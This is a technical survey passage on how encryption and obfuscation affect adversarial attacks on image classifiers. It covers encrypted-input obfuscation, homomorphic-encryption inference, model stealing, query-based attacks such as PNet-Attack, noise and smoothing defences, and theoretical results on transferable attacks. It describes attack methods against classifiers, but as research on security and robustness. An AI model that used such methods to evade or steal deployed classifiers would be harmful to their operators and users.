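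A publisher can safely use each garbling for only one input. Suppose the sensor next measures smoke and a temperature of 1, and sends S₁, H₀ and L₁. The host now has both labels for s and both for h. It can combine them in four ways, two of which are inputs the sensor never measured. In general, if two inputs differ in d bits, the host can run the program on 2ᵈ inputs.

For images, this would give the host the query access that the scheme was meant to block. Even a small CIFAR-10 image has 24,576 bits. If the sensor sent two images that differed in 10,000 of those bits, the host could run the program on any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ images, changing one bit at a time. If it knew one of the original images, it would also know which bit value each label stood for.

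The publisher can avoid this by sending a fresh garbling for every image, but each one is very large. For a circuit with a billion gates, four rows per gate and at least 16 bytes per row, each answer requires at least 64 gigabytes. *Reusable Garbled Circuits and Succinct Functional Encryption* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Popa, 2013) introduced the first garbled circuits that stay secure over many inputs. Whoever runs the program needs a new token from the key holder for each input, much as in encrypted-input obfuscation. However, the construction takes far more computation to evaluate than an ordinary garbled circuit because it runs homomorphic encryption inside other encryption schemes.

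### Cheaper tests for ranges and trees

Di Crescenzo and colleagues also give much faster constructions for two simpler kinds of program: range tests, which check whether a number lies between two secret limits, and decision trees, which can use a range test at each node. They report that both constructions add only a small constant overhead to the unprotected program.

A well-known prefix technique illustrates how a range test on encrypted data can take so little computation. Suppose the secret range is 6 to 11 and the inputs are four-bit numbers. Two wildcard patterns cover the range exactly: 011\* matches 6 and 7, and 10\*\* matches 8 to 11. The publisher uses the key to turn each pattern into a random-looking tag and stores the two tags in the program.

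If the sensor measures 9, which is 1001 in binary, it sends the tags for 1\*\*\*, 10\*\*, 100\* and 1001. One of these matches a stored tag, so the host returns yes. If the sensor measures 12, or 1100, it sends the tags for 1\*\*\*, 11\*\*, 110\* and 1100. None of them match, so the host returns no. The host only compares a few strings and never decrypts a table.

This basic form of the technique does not meet the security condition. The tags repeat, so the host can see when two readings begin with the same bits, even if both are outside the range. A tree that tests several features has a worse problem, because the host could combine one image's tags for one feature with another image's tags for a different feature. Reusing a garbled circuit creates the same problem, except that the host mixes bits instead of whole features. A secure construction for many inputs has to hide the repetition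 and tie all of each image's tags together.

### The 2021 image classifier

The team then turned to classifiers. Di Crescenzo, Coan and colleagues (2020) announced the idea in a one-page workshop paper, *Securing Classifiers Against Both White-Box and Black-Box Attacks using Encrypted-Input Obfuscation*. The full version followed in 2021, with an image classifier and an obfuscator designed for it.

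The obfuscator restricts the choice of classifier. A more powerful one, such as k-nearest neighbour, which labels an image by finding the most similar training images, would be somewhat more accurate, but Di Crescenzo and colleagues note that nobody knows an efficient obfuscator for it. A deep network would be even harder to obfuscate efficiently. The general construction could garble one in principle, but only with the per-image overhead described above.

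The theorem states that the protected classifier is secure against two kinds of attack, provided that secure symmetric encryption exists. In an inspection attack, the attacker can read all of the program's code. In a black-box attack, the attacker has access to the program's inputs and outputs.

This is about as mild an assumption as any in cryptography. Symmetric encryption protects bank transfers and private messages, and it is possible if any functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. As in the argument about encrypted cats and dogs, any successful attack would provide a way to break the encryption. No such argument supports block-wise scrambling, so a cleverer attack could defeat it without any progress in codebreaking.

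The theorem defines security by what an attacker can learn about the program, so it does not imply that the classifier labels altered images correctly. The protected program computes the same function as the unprotected one and therefore has the same adversarial examples. An attacker at the host cannot use the protected program to search for them, but can still use a surrogate trained on public images, which requires no access to the program.

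### Tampering before the sensor encrypts

Consider an attacker who never touches the program or its ciphertexts and instead puts a sticker on a road sign. A trusted camera photographs the altered sign, encrypts the picture with the correct key and sends it to the host. If x is the picture the camera would have taken and x + ρ is the one it takes, correctness gives

P̂ run on the encryption of x + ρ = P(x + ρ).

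If the sticker fools the original classifier, it also fools the protected one, except with negligible probability. This happens even though the encryption has worked perfectly and the security proof holds.

Datta and Shadbolt (2022) study attackers who change the physical scene so that an image-processing system produces an obscured picture of them. The researchers carried out a version of this attack against models that sharpen low-resolution images. Their system does not use encryption, but encrypting the camera's output would not undo a change made in front of the lens.

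In their 2021 paper, Di Crescenzo and colleagues define a black-box attack as access to the program's inputs and outputs. A protected program's inputs are ciphertexts, so this definition does not cover the attacker with the sticker, who instead chooses what the sensor encrypts.

Broadening the security definition to cover an attacker who can choose what the sensor measures and see the answers would not help. Correctness guarantees that this attacker learns the value of P on the chosen inputs. For the one-bit program, a single chosen measurement reveals b. The broader definition would have to let the simulator query P too, so it would guarantee no more than ordinary obfuscation, which the new model was meant to improve on.

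How much this matters depends on where the sensor is. In an electricity grid, a householder can choose a meter's readings by switching appliances on and off. In a public place, an attacker can show a camera a series of pictures on a screen and watch how the system reacts, for instance whether a gate opens. At five seconds per picture, 1,000 queries take less than an hour and a half. The attack is harder than with a digital file, because lighting and camera noise can wipe out a change of a few brightness levels, and somebody may notice. But a person who puts a sticker on a sign is not bound by the 8/255 limit and can make changes large enough for the camera to pick up.

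## The case that homomorphic encryption gives privacy and not robustness

Di Crescenzo and colleagues use encryption to stop whoever runs a program from choosing its inputs. Homomorphic encryption instead keeps inputs private, so a hospital can use another company's classifier without showing the company its patients' scans. But the encryption doesn't stop the hospital, or anyone who tampers with its files, from submitting an adversarial example.

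### One query from start to finish

*nGraph-HE* (2018), a paper on software for running neural networks on encrypted data, gives the basic requirement. If E encrypts, D decrypts and f is the classifier, the server needs a function g that works on ciphertexts and satisfies

f(x) = D(g(E(x))).

A query then goes as follows:

1. The user generates a pair of keys, keeps the secret one and gives the server the public one.
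2. The user encrypts the image x and sends E(x).
3. The server applies g to the ciphertext, one network layer at a time.
4. The server returns an encrypted score for each class.
5. The user decrypts the scores and takes the class with the highest.

CKKS, the standard scheme for this work, supports only addition, multiplication and rotation, which shifts the numbers packed inside a ciphertext. These operations can compute the weighted sums in each layer, but not ReLU, the function most networks apply between layers to turn negative numbers into 0 and leave the rest unchanged. The designer has to replace ReLU with a polynomial, such as a square.

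### The same wrong label

A single neuron shows why the encryption does not affect an attack. Suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, with values from 0 to 255. The neuron computes the score 5x₁ − 5x₂, and the label is "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The original image is (52, 50). The attacker lowers x₁ by 3 and raises x₂ by 3, giving (49, 53).

Real homomorphic encryption uses very large numbers, but random masks can stand in for it here. The user adds a fresh random number to each pixel, keeps only the last three digits and sends the result. The server applies the weights to the masked pixels, again keeping only the last three digits. The user then subtracts the masks' contribution, which is 5 times the first mask minus 5 times the second.

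| | Original image | Adversarial image |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 52, 50 | 49, 53 |
| Random masks | 417, 880 | 238, 615 |
| Numbers the server receives | 469, 930 | 287, 668 |
| Server's result | 695 | 95 |
| Masks' contribution | 685 | 115 |
| Score after the user removes it | 10 ("cat") | −20 ("dog") |

The server learns nothing about the pixel, because every masked value is equally likely whatever the pixel was. The scores still exactly match those the neuron gives without encryption, including the wrong one. The same holds for a full network, because f(x) = D(g(E(x))) applies to every input, including the perturbed input x + ρ.

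In practice the two sides are only approximately equal. Kern, Manino and colleagues (2026), in *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows*, write the output of a CKKS network as

encrypted output = f(x) + polynomial error + encryption noise.

Replacing functions such as ReLU with polynomials adds an error that is the same every time for a given input, and encryption adds random noise. These errors don't change the label if together they shift each score by less than half the gap between the two highest scores. An attacker can therefore usually keep an adversarial example working despite them by slightly increasing the wrong class's lead.

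The polynomial can also create a weakness that the original network lacks. On the range from −1 to 1, the quadratic x²/2 + x/2 + 1/16 never differs from ReLU by more than 1/16, but at x = −10, ReLU gives 0 and the quadratic gives about 45. The next layer then receives a number far outside its own range, and its polynomial makes the error larger. Designers usually choose the ranges by running sample inputs, so an unusual input can exceed them. Kern and colleagues wrote an algorithm that looks for such inputs. On a CIFAR-10 network, it made small changes to ordinary images and corrupted the output for about 47% of them.

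They also offer a remedy, which calculates provable limits on the value at every neuron for any permitted input, including adversarial ones. A network built within those limits cannot overflow, and its output stays within a known distance of the original network's. The encrypted network therefore copies the original more faithfully, including its errors on adversarial examples.

### What the server can no longer see

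A company that receives readable images can look for signs of an attack, such as unusual noise or a long series of nearly identical pictures from one account. In *Model Stealing Attacks On FHE-based Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning through Adversarial Examples*, Chaturvedi, Chakraborty and colleagues point out that encryption hides both signs. An encrypted adversarial image looks like any other ciphertext, and so does each near-copy of an earlier picture. The attacker also doesn't need to keep the changes small while searching, because nobody at the company will see them.

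Chaturvedi and colleagues copied a small network running on Concrete-ML, an open-source framework for encrypted inference. They sent it altered images and trained their own network on its outputs. After 5,000 queries, about a tenth of the number of images in the original training set, the copy was only 7% less accurate than the original. An attacker could use such a copy as a surrogate to compute adversarial examples.

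Encryption hides only the contents of the queries. The company still knows who sent each query and how many each user sent, so it can charge for queries or limit them.

Sheikhalishahi, Nateghizad and colleagues (2019), in *On the Statistical Detection of Adversarial Instances over Encrypted Data*, tried to restore some of the server's lost ability to inspect inputs. They designed a framework that runs a statistical test for adversarial inputs on encrypted data, and found its computational overhead practical. But in the arrangement described above, the result of any test is encrypted under the user's key, so the server cannot read any warning it computes.

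The server can still withhold the scores for a suspicious input. It multiplies every score by 1 − t before returning it, where t is an encrypted flag equal to 1 if the input is suspicious and 0 otherwise. A flagged user then gets only zeros. An attacker who gets zeros learns that the test caught this attempt, and can adjust the image and try again.

Calculating t takes a lot of computation. A program on ciphertexts runs a fixed sequence of operations, so it can't check whether a number exceeds a threshold and then choose what to do next, as a program on readable data can. It must calculate every branch and combine the results, and it must build the comparison from additions and multiplications. One way is to apply (3x − x³)/2 repeatedly, which moves a number between −1 and 1 towards the end with the same sign. Starting from 0.1, eight rounds give 0.998. Starting from 0.001 takes many more.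 Each round uses up some of the limited number of successive multiplications that the ciphertext allows, and a defence with many comparisons soon becomes slow.

### Adding noise to the answers

Xue, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Audit and Improve Robustness of Private Neural Networks on Encrypted Data*, looked for a defence that does not require seeing the input. They called their attack PNet-Attack and their defence RPNet. Xue, Zheng and Lou (2026), in *RobPI*, present an extended version of this work under new names, with largely the same results.

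Most work on private inference assumes that users follow the protocol honestly. RobPI assumes that the server follows the protocol but the client is malicious. The client can choose any inputs and wants a particular answer, for example to make a face-recognition system accept them as an administrator. The client also decrypts the score for every class, which makes it much easier to search for an adversarial example.

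PNet-Attack treats an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine detail. It adds or subtracts one pattern at a time, starting with the broadest, and keeps the change if the score of the correct class falls. The steps shrink as the patterns get finer.

The experiments used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of retina photographs for diagnosing diabetic eye disease. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a chosen one. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, PNet-Attack succeeded in 94.38% of untargeted attacks, averaging 99.8 queries, and 94.22% of targeted attacks, averaging 201.5. On the retina photographs, it succeeded in 89.92% of untargeted attacks and 76.48% of targeted ones.

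SimBA-DCT, an earlier attack that also works with wave patterns, needed 302.4 queries on average for targeted CIFAR-10 attacks and succeeded in 73.98% of them. PNet-Attack needed about a third fewer queries, although the 2026 paper reports a three- to eightfold reduction. The typical targeted change is also large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, its ℓ2 norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is nearly three times the maximum that an 8/255 budget allows.

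Older attacks did worse on these networks than on ordinary ones. Xue and colleagues attribute the difference to the networks' rounded numbers and square functions. An unencrypted network with the same features should be just as hard to attack.

RPNet's defence is to add random noise to the encrypted scores before returning them. The attacker decides whether to keep a change by comparing two answers. Let A be the true difference between them and σ the standard deviation of the noise. The noise reverses the sign of the difference, and so misleads the attacker, with probability

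½ − ½ erf(|A| / 2σ),

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1. In the experiments σ was 0.1. If a change lowers the score by 0.02, the attacker draws the wrong conclusion about 44% of the time, which is little better than tossing a coin. An honest user loses much less, because the same formula gives the chance that noise swaps the two highest scores. On most CIFAR-10 images the gap between those scores was more than 0.5, for which the chance is about 0.02%.

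Earlier defences added noise to the input instead. Xue and colleagues found that this noise fades as it passes through the square functions, so too little reaches the scores. They also introduced dynamic noise training, which adds noise to the training images at a new random level for each pass through the data. This makes the network less sensitive to noise in general.

The table gives results for CIFAR-10, with about 200 queries per image for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones.

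| Defence | Clean accuracy | Untargeted attacks that failed | Targeted attacks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on the input | 72.86% | 2.03% | 39.22% |
| Noise on the input, and noise in training | 73.71% | 10.39% | 56.33% |
| Adversarial training | 67.88% | 49.08% | 86.20% |
| Noise on the scores | 74.10% | 56.17% | 88.04% |
| Noise on the scores, with dynamic noise training | 74.55% | 63.36% | 91.88% |

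Both papers describe 91.88% as the reduction in the attack success rate. The tables show that it is the share of targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 that failed within about 300 queries, so 8.12% still succeeded. The success rate on the undefended network was 94.22%, so the reduction was 86 percentage points. The 91.88% figure is also the most favourable one available. More than a third of untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 still succeeded, as did a third of those on the retina photographs.

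An attacker can reduce the noise by sending the same image several times and averaging the answers. When Xue and colleagues tested this in 2026, averaging three answers lowered the failure rate of targeted CIFAR-10 attacks from 91.88% to 83.52%, but averaging five brought it back to 91.98%. The rate rose again because they kept the total at about 300 queries, so an attacker who sent everything five times could try only about 60 changes. An attacker with several thousand queries would not face this trade-off, although each query to an encrypted network takes about a thousand times as long as a query to an unencrypted one.

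RobPI has two countermeasures against averaging. One gives the noise a mean of 3 instead of 0, which raised the failure rate from 83.52% to 90.74%. It is unclear why this would work in general, since a constant shift cancels out when the attacker subtracts one answer from another. The other adds noise to the features, the numbers that enter the network's last layer. This raised the failure rate to 85.77% but cut clean accuracy to 70.83%.

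All the attacks in both papers search for adversarial examples by querying the defended network. Noise in the network's outputs would do little against an adversarial example that the attacker has already computed on a surrogate, because noise rarely changes an image's label when one class scores well above the others.

### Randomized smoothing on ciphertexts

In *Private and Reliable Neural Network Inference*, Jovanović, Fischer and colleagues (2022) went further and gave users a mathematical guarantee. It comes from randomized smoothing, an existing method for ordinary networks. The operator makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common label. A small change to the image can shift the vote only slightly, so it cannot overturn a large majority.

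Let σ now be the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel value, and let p be the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the label k. If

p > Φ(R/σ),

then no change with an ℓ2 norm below R can stop k from winning. Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For CIFAR-10, Jovanović and colleagues used σ = 0.25 and R = 0.17, so the network had to give the same label to more than 75% of all possible noisy copies.

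Their system, Phoenix, carries out the procedure without decrypting anything:

1. The user sends one encrypted image. The server duplicates the ciphertext and adds noise to each copy, which it can do because CKKS allows anyone to add a known number to a ciphertext.
2. The server runs the network on every copy and gets encrypted scores.
3. It converts each set of scores into a vote, with 1 for the highest class and 0 for the rest.
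4. It adds up the votes.
5. It checks whether the likely winner has enough votes and returns the result to the user.

Finding the highest score in step 3 requires comparisons. Phoenix subtracts the scores from one another, uses a polynomial to turn each difference into roughly +1 or −1, and adds up the results for each class. With scores of 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the class that scored 0.4 gets a total of 3, while the others get 1, −1 and −3. Subtracting a suitable number from each total leaves only the winner positive, and applying the polynomial again produces the vote 0, 1, 0, 0.

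Step 5 normally uses a statistical formula that would be very slow to compute on ciphertexts. But the number of votes needed does not depend on the image, so the server calculates it beforehand on unencrypted numbers. It then subtracts one less than this number from the winner's votes. If a class needs 6 votes and the three classes get 2, 3 and 9, the user decrypts 0, 0 and 4. A positive number means the guarantee holds for that class. If no number is positive, the user should discard the prediction.

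The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − ξ, no change smaller than R would alter the label. The error ξ includes both unlucky sampling and failures of the approximations. Jovanović and colleagues report that it was at most 1.2% for every model they tested. They estimated part of it from test images, with 90% confidence.

This protects an honest user if someone slightly alters their image before it is encrypted. If the alteration is smaller than R and the guarantee holds, the user gets the same label as for the original image. That label may still be wrong, since the network can give the same wrong label to an image and all its neighbours. A malicious client can also keep searching for a larger alteration that changes the label.

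On CIFAR-10, Phoenix returned a guarantee for 47.7% of test images and took about 110 minutes per image. The guarantee covers only very small changes. If an attacker can change every value in the image, an ℓ2 limit of R covers changes of up to R/√d per value, where d is the number of values. With R = 0.17 and d = 3,072, that is about 0.8/255, or less than one brightness level, compared with the usual limit of 8/255.

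Jovanović and colleagues compared Phoenix with ordinary smoothing to see whether encryption affected the results. On the full test sets, they simulated the encrypted arithmetic because real encryption would have taken too long, and the outcomes agreed at least 99.97% of the time. With real encryption, which they tested on about 100 examples for each of three models, the outcomes always agreed. The robustness therefore comes entirely from the smoothing, and Phoenix's contribution is to preserve it while hiding the image.

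### Encrypting the weights instead

One can also encrypt the classifier and leave the image readable. *nGraph-HE* mentioned this option in 2018 as a way to protect a company's proprietary model. In the neuron above, the machine would hold encryptions of the weights 5 and −5. It would multiply them by the readable pixels 52 and 50 and add the results. This would give an encryption of the score, 10, which only someone with the secret key could read.

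*Vulnerability of Transfer-Learned Neural Networks to Data Reconstruction Attacks in Small-Data Regime* (Maciazek and Allison, 2025) explains why someone might want to hide the weights. The paper's later title, *Securing Transfer-Learned Networks with Reverse Homomorphic Encryption*, refers to an arrangement in which only a trusted party can decrypt the classifier's decision.

The tested attacks are designed to recover training images from a network's weights, not to cause a wrong label. The target networks were trained on a large public dataset and then adapted to a new task by retraining the last layers on 10 to 40 private images. The attacker knows the weights, the training method, and the number and kind of private images. The attacker trains many similar networks on other images, then trains a "reconstructor" network to reconstruct training images from weights.

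With 10 private images, the reconstructor produced a close match to one of them for 63.6% of MNIST networks, 38.8% of CIFAR-10 networks and 44.1% of networks trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. Maciazek and Allison also compared the reconstructions with unrelated sets of images to measure how often matches occur by chance, and the rates were 1.8%, 6.3% and 0.3%. Adding enough noise during training to stop the attack reduced accuracy by 10 to 30 percentage points. Encrypting the weights would also block the attack, because the reconstructor needs readable weights as input.

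The reversed arrangement would also hinder an attacker trying to create adversarial examples on the machine that runs the classifier. They could not calculate gradients from encrypted weights, or check whether a change had helped by reading the scores, which ordinary homomorphic inference gives to a malicious client. But as with Di Crescenzo and colleagues' protected programs, the protection weakens if the attacker can watch what happens after each decision. The attacker can also easily start building a surrogate when most of the network comes from a public model.

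## The case that encryption can help the attacker

Encryption hides an input from anyone without the key, which can include the defender if the classifier accepts ciphertexts. Theorists have built classification tasks in which an attacker can use encryption to send misleading inputs that no efficient defender can detect. An earlier theoretical result instead used cryptography to protect the classifier.

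### Signatures that help the defender

Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) proved in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* that, for at least some tasks, a classifier can have adversarial examples that are too hard for an efficient attacker to find. They compare this attacker, whose running time is polynomial, with one whose running time is unbounded. Both start from a natural input and may change only a limited number of its bits.

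The construction uses digital signatures. A signer uses a secret signing key to compute a short string σ, the signature, for a message, and anyone with the matching verification key vk can check that σ is valid for that message. Without the signing key, no efficient attacker can sign a new message, even after seeing signatures on other messages.

Garg and colleagues take any classifier h that small changes can fool and build a new task around it:

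1. Draw an ordinary input x with its label y.
2. Generate a fresh pair of keys and sign x, which gives σ.
3. Write vk in an error-correcting code, which adds enough redundancy for a reader to recover vk even if some of the bits have changed.
4. The new input is x, σ and the coded vk together. Its label is still y.

The new classifier decodes the verification key vk and uses it to check the signature σ. If σ is valid for x, the classifier returns h(x). If not, it rejects the input as tampered with, and the attack fails.

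Suppose the signature has 256 bits, the code can correct 500 changed bits, and the attacker may change 500 bits in all. Suppose also that changing 20 bits of x is enough to fool h. An efficient attacker can find the altered input x′, but the old signature does not match it and the attacker cannot make a new one. Switching to the attacker's own key pair would take more than 500 changes to the coded key. An unbounded attacker can search the 2²⁵⁶ possible signatures for one that fits x′, and then needs at most 276 changes, 20 to x and up to 256 to the signature.

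If h mislabels a share α of natural inputs, and an unbounded attacker can fool it on a share β, then an efficient attacker can fool the new classifier with probability at most α plus a negligible amount. An unbounded attacker still succeeds with probability at least β.

The first design used one key pair for the whole task. Garg and colleagues dropped it because the learner would have needed vk as a hint in addition to the examples, and if hints were allowed, the hint could simply be a robust classifier. Using fresh keys for each input removes the need for a hint but lets an attacker swap in a different key, so the design needs the code.

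The result depends heavily on how Garg and colleagues built the task. The signature shows that nobody has altered x, but h is as fragile as before. Anyone can also generate a key pair, sign an altered picture and assemble a valid input, and the classifier will return h's wrong label for it. The theorem excludes this attack only because it counts changed bits and the new coded key differs from the old one in too many of them, although a person looking at the picture would not see any of those differences.

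Some classifiers, such as one that reads traffic signs for a moving car, cannot reject an input. For this case Garg and colleagues give a second task, though its classifier only checks signatures. The label is 1 if the input carries a valid signature and 0 if it does not. Each input contains many copies of the signature, and the classifier returns 1 if any copy is valid. An attacker would have to spoil every copy to change a 1 to a 0, which takes more changes than the attacker is allowed, and would have to forge a signature to change a 0 to a 1. Efficient attackers therefore almost never succeed. An unbounded attacker can find a valid signature by search and write it over one copy, which fools the classifier on the half of the inputs labelled 0.

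Garg and colleagues also proved a converse. Suppose natural inputs are easy to generate and unbounded attackers succeed noticeably more often than efficient ones. Then finding a small change that makes h mislabel x is a problem whose solutions are easy to check but often too hard for efficient attackers to find. Combining many such problems produces logical formulas that almost always have a solution, but no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding one. A gap between the two kinds of attacker therefore requires the kind of hard problem on which cryptography depends. Garg and colleagues left open whether such a gap is possible for a natural problem such as image classification.

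### Transferable attacks and adversarial defences

*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2026) defines a property that requires one attack to fool every defender up to a certain size. This is much stronger than the transfer seen in experiments. Size means the number of logic gates in a circuit, which is roughly its running time.

In this argument, a task is a random choice of a distribution of natural inputs and a rule h that gives each input its true label. The attacker and the defender both know how the choice is made, but they learn about the particular distribution and rule only from labelled examples. Without the random choice, a defender could have all the right answers built in.

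A transferable attack is a single procedure that produces inputs without seeing any model. The defender responds to each input with a label and a flag, which is 1 if the defender suspects an attack and 0 otherwise. Against every defender up to the given size, the attack must satisfy two conditions:

- **Transferability.** The defender's label is wrong with probability at least c.
- **Indistinguishability.** The probability that the defender flags an attack input differs by less than s from the probability that it flags a natural one.

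An attacker can easily meet either condition alone, by sending bizarre inputs that no small circuit labels correctly or by passing on natural inputs unchanged. The definition sets no perturbation budget, so the attacker may send any input that passes for a natural one.

In an adversarial defence, the defender first publishes a model f that is accurate on natural inputs and a rule for flagging suspicious inputs, keeping secret only a random string that the rule uses. The attacker studies both and then chooses attack inputs. Against every attacker up to a given size, either f must label most of the attack inputs correctly, or the rule must flag them at a noticeably different rate from natural inputs.

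In principle, a task could have neither a transferable attack nor an adversarial defence. If it has no transferable attack, then for each attack, some defender withstands it. But there may be no single defender that withstands them all, which is what an adversarial defence requires.

### Lines on a circle

Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, used homomorphic encryption to construct a task with a transferable attack. (Głuch is the Gluch of the later paper.)

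The task uses evenly spaced points on a circle, divided by a secret line through the centre. Points on one side are labelled +1 and those on the other −1. Half of the natural inputs are random points, unencrypted and with unencrypted labels, and the other half are encryptions of random points, with labels that are also encrypted. Every input comes with the public key, so anyone can encrypt a point. A defender can still answer an encrypted input by running a learned classifier on the ciphertext and returning the encrypted result.

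Let ε be the error rate that an ordinary learner reaches on natural inputs, here 0.01. The attack counts as successful if the defender's error rate on the attacker's inputs exceeds 2ε. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Collect labelled points in the clear and find a line that fits them. The number needed is proportional to 1/ε, and a few hundred are enough for an error of about 1%.
2. Choose a random point close to where this line crosses the circle, from a strip that covers about 1% of the circle.
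3. Encrypt the point with the public key.
4. Toss a coin. On heads, send the encrypted point. On tails, send an ordinary random point in the clear.

The attacker only needs to choose a point near the true line, where labels are hardest to get right, and does not need to know the point's correct label.

Suppose the defender can learn from 500 labelled points. The examples nearest to the true line will usually leave a gap on either side of it, and the defender has to guess where in the gap the line runs. Głuch and colleagues prove that a learner with K examples has at most a 3% chance of an error rate of 1/(2K) or less, which is 0.1% here, or 10ε². The defender's mistakes are concentrated near the line, so they take up about 0.001 of the circle within a strip that covers 0.01 of it. The chance of a wrong answer on an encrypted attack point is therefore about

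10ε² / ε = 10ε = 0.1.

The attacker sends such a point only half the time, so the overall error rate is about 5ε, or 5%. The same defender mislabels only about 0.1% of natural inputs. In the full version of the attack, the attacker sends 16/ε inputs, which is 1,600 here. At a 5% error rate, about 80 of the answers are wrong, which exceeds the 2ε threshold of 32.

The defender cannot avoid this by classifying more carefully inside the strip. A modest number of examples is enough to determine nearly all the labels outside the strip, so a defender who also classified accurately inside it would have a lower overall error rate than the proof allows.

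The attack is also hard to detect. The clear points are as random as natural ones, and the mix of clear and encrypted points is the same. Only the contents of the ciphertexts differ, and the defender could not tell encryptions of points near the line from encryptions of random points without breaking the encryption. The defender could test homomorphically whether a point is close to the line, but the result would be encrypted too, as with a company's checks on its clients' ciphertexts.

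Without the encryption, the defender would win. Głuch and colleagues show that a task has a defence, even against unbounded attackers, if its possible labelling rules are simple enough in a technical sense, and the plain circle task meets this condition. The later paper by Głuch and colleagues gives a simple example in which inputs are whole numbers, and those at or above a secret cutoff are labelled 1. The defender flags any number between the largest example labelled 0 and the smallest labelled 1. The model can be wrong only in that gap, so the defender flags every mistake. At most 3% of natural inputs fall there if the defender has enough examples to be 99% sure of an error rate below 1%.

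The attack requires some inputs to be encrypted and others to be in the clear. If every input were encrypted, the attacker could learn a classifier only in encrypted form and would not know which points were near the decision boundary. The defender would notice too many points near the boundary if all of them were in the clear. The attacker must also be able to encrypt a chosen point, which the public key allows here. An attacker at the host in Di Crescenzo and colleagues' scheme could not do this without the key, which it lacks.

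The theorem allows the attacker to be smaller than the defenders. The attacker has a circuit of size 10³/ε^1.3, while defenders can have size up to 1/(100ε²). The defenders' limit grows faster as ε shrinks, but with these constants it exceeds the attacker's size only when ε is below about 7 × 10⁻⁸. The example with ε = 0.01 illustrates the proportions in the proof but is not a case the theorem covers.

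### A simpler attack with public-key encryption

Gluch and colleagues later found a task that needs only ordinary public-key encryption, a weaker assumption than homomorphic encryption. A natural input consists of a public key, a random bit y and an encryption of the same bit:

(pk, y, Enc(pk, y)).

The label is y. Learning this task is trivial, because a model can read the answer from the visible bit. Officially, though, the true label of any input with the right public key is the bit inside the ciphertext. The attacker takes advantage of this by choosing two bits y and y′ independently at random and sending

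(pk, y′, Enc(pk, y)).

| Visible bit | Encrypted bit (true label) | Share of natural inputs | Share of attack inputs | Answer of a model that reads the visible bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ½ | ¼ | Correct |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | ¼ | Wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | ¼ | Wrong |
| 1 | 1 | ½ | ¼ | Correct |

The obvious model is always right on natural inputs and wrong on half of the attack inputs. No efficient defender can do noticeably better on the attack inputs. If one could label them correctly with probability well above ½, an eavesdropper could use it to break the encryption. To learn which bit a ciphertext contained, the eavesdropper would put a random visible bit in front of it, give the result to the defender and read the answer from the defender's label. The eavesdropper could make any labelled examples the defender needed using only the public key.

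A similar argument shows that the attack goes undetected. Let p(a, b) be the probability that the defender flags an input with visible bit a and encrypted bit b. From the shares in the table, the flag rate on attack inputs minus the rate on natural inputs is

¼ [p(0, 1) − p(0, 0)] + ¼ [p(1, 0) − p(1, 1)].

Within each bracket, the visible bit stays the same and only the encrypted bit changes. If the total had a noticeable absolute value e, at least one bracket would have an absolute value of 2e or more. The defender's flag would then help distinguish encryptions of 0 from encryptions of 1, which semantic security rules out.

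Gluch and colleagues extend the trick to any task with two labels. They attach an encryption of 0 to every natural input and define an encryption of 1 as reversing the label. If the original task is to tell cats from dogs, a cat picture with an encrypted 1 attached counts as a dog. The attacker attaches an encryption of a random bit to a natural picture, and efficient defenders can do no better than guess the label.

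The defender fails only because the new labelling rule depends on a secret key that the defender does not have. The attacker does not alter the picture, and a classifier for the original task would still label it correctly, so this failure does not show that every image classifier is vulnerable.

### Either an attack or a defence

For classification in general, Gluch and colleagues prove that at least one of the two always exists if one side has a large enough advantage in resources. Fix a size S, and take any two-label task that circuits somewhat smaller than √S can learn. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the task has at least one of the following:

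- a transferable attack of size S that works against all defenders of size √S, or
- an adversarial defence of size S that works against all attackers of size √S.

For example, if the stronger side has a trillion gates, its opponents have about a million. Which of the two exists may depend on input length.

The proof treats the contest as a game between an attacker and a defender, each a circuit of size about √S. The defender's score is the probability that it labels the attacker's input correctly, plus the amount by which its flag separates attack inputs from natural ones. (The full proof gives the two terms different weights.) The defender tries to maximize this score, and the attacker tries to minimize it. By von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem, the game has a value that each side can secure by choosing at random among its circuits with suitable probabilities.

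The best random mixture might involve a huge number of circuits, but a 1994 theorem by Richard Lipton and Neal Young shows that a small selection, mixed in equal proportions, does almost as well. The number needed grows with the logarithm of the number of circuits available to the opponent. For circuits of size s, that logarithm is about s log s. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the mixture therefore contains about s circuits of size s and has a total size of about s², which is why the stronger side needs the square of its opponent's resources.

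If the value of the game is low, the attacker's mixture keeps both terms small against every small defender, so it is a transferable attack. If the value is high, the defender has a strong mixture B, but publishing B would be risky because its guarantee depends on the attacker not knowing B's random choices. The defender therefore publishes an ordinary learned model f and uses B privately for flagging. The defender tosses a secret coin to choose between two rules: flag an input if B flags it, or flag it if B and f label it differently.

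If an attack often fools f, B must either flag the attack inputs at an unusual rate or label most of them correctly, because the value is high. An unusual flag rate exposes the attack under the first rule. If B instead labels most of the inputs correctly, its labels often differ from f's wrong ones, which exposes the attack under the second rule.

This last step works because every input has exactly one correct label, so if two answers disagree, at least one is wrong. When an input has many valid answers, two different answers can both be correct, and Gluch and colleagues construct a generative task that has neither an attack nor a defence just below the quadratic gap. The theorem also does not cover the circle task, because an encrypted point has many valid encrypted labels.

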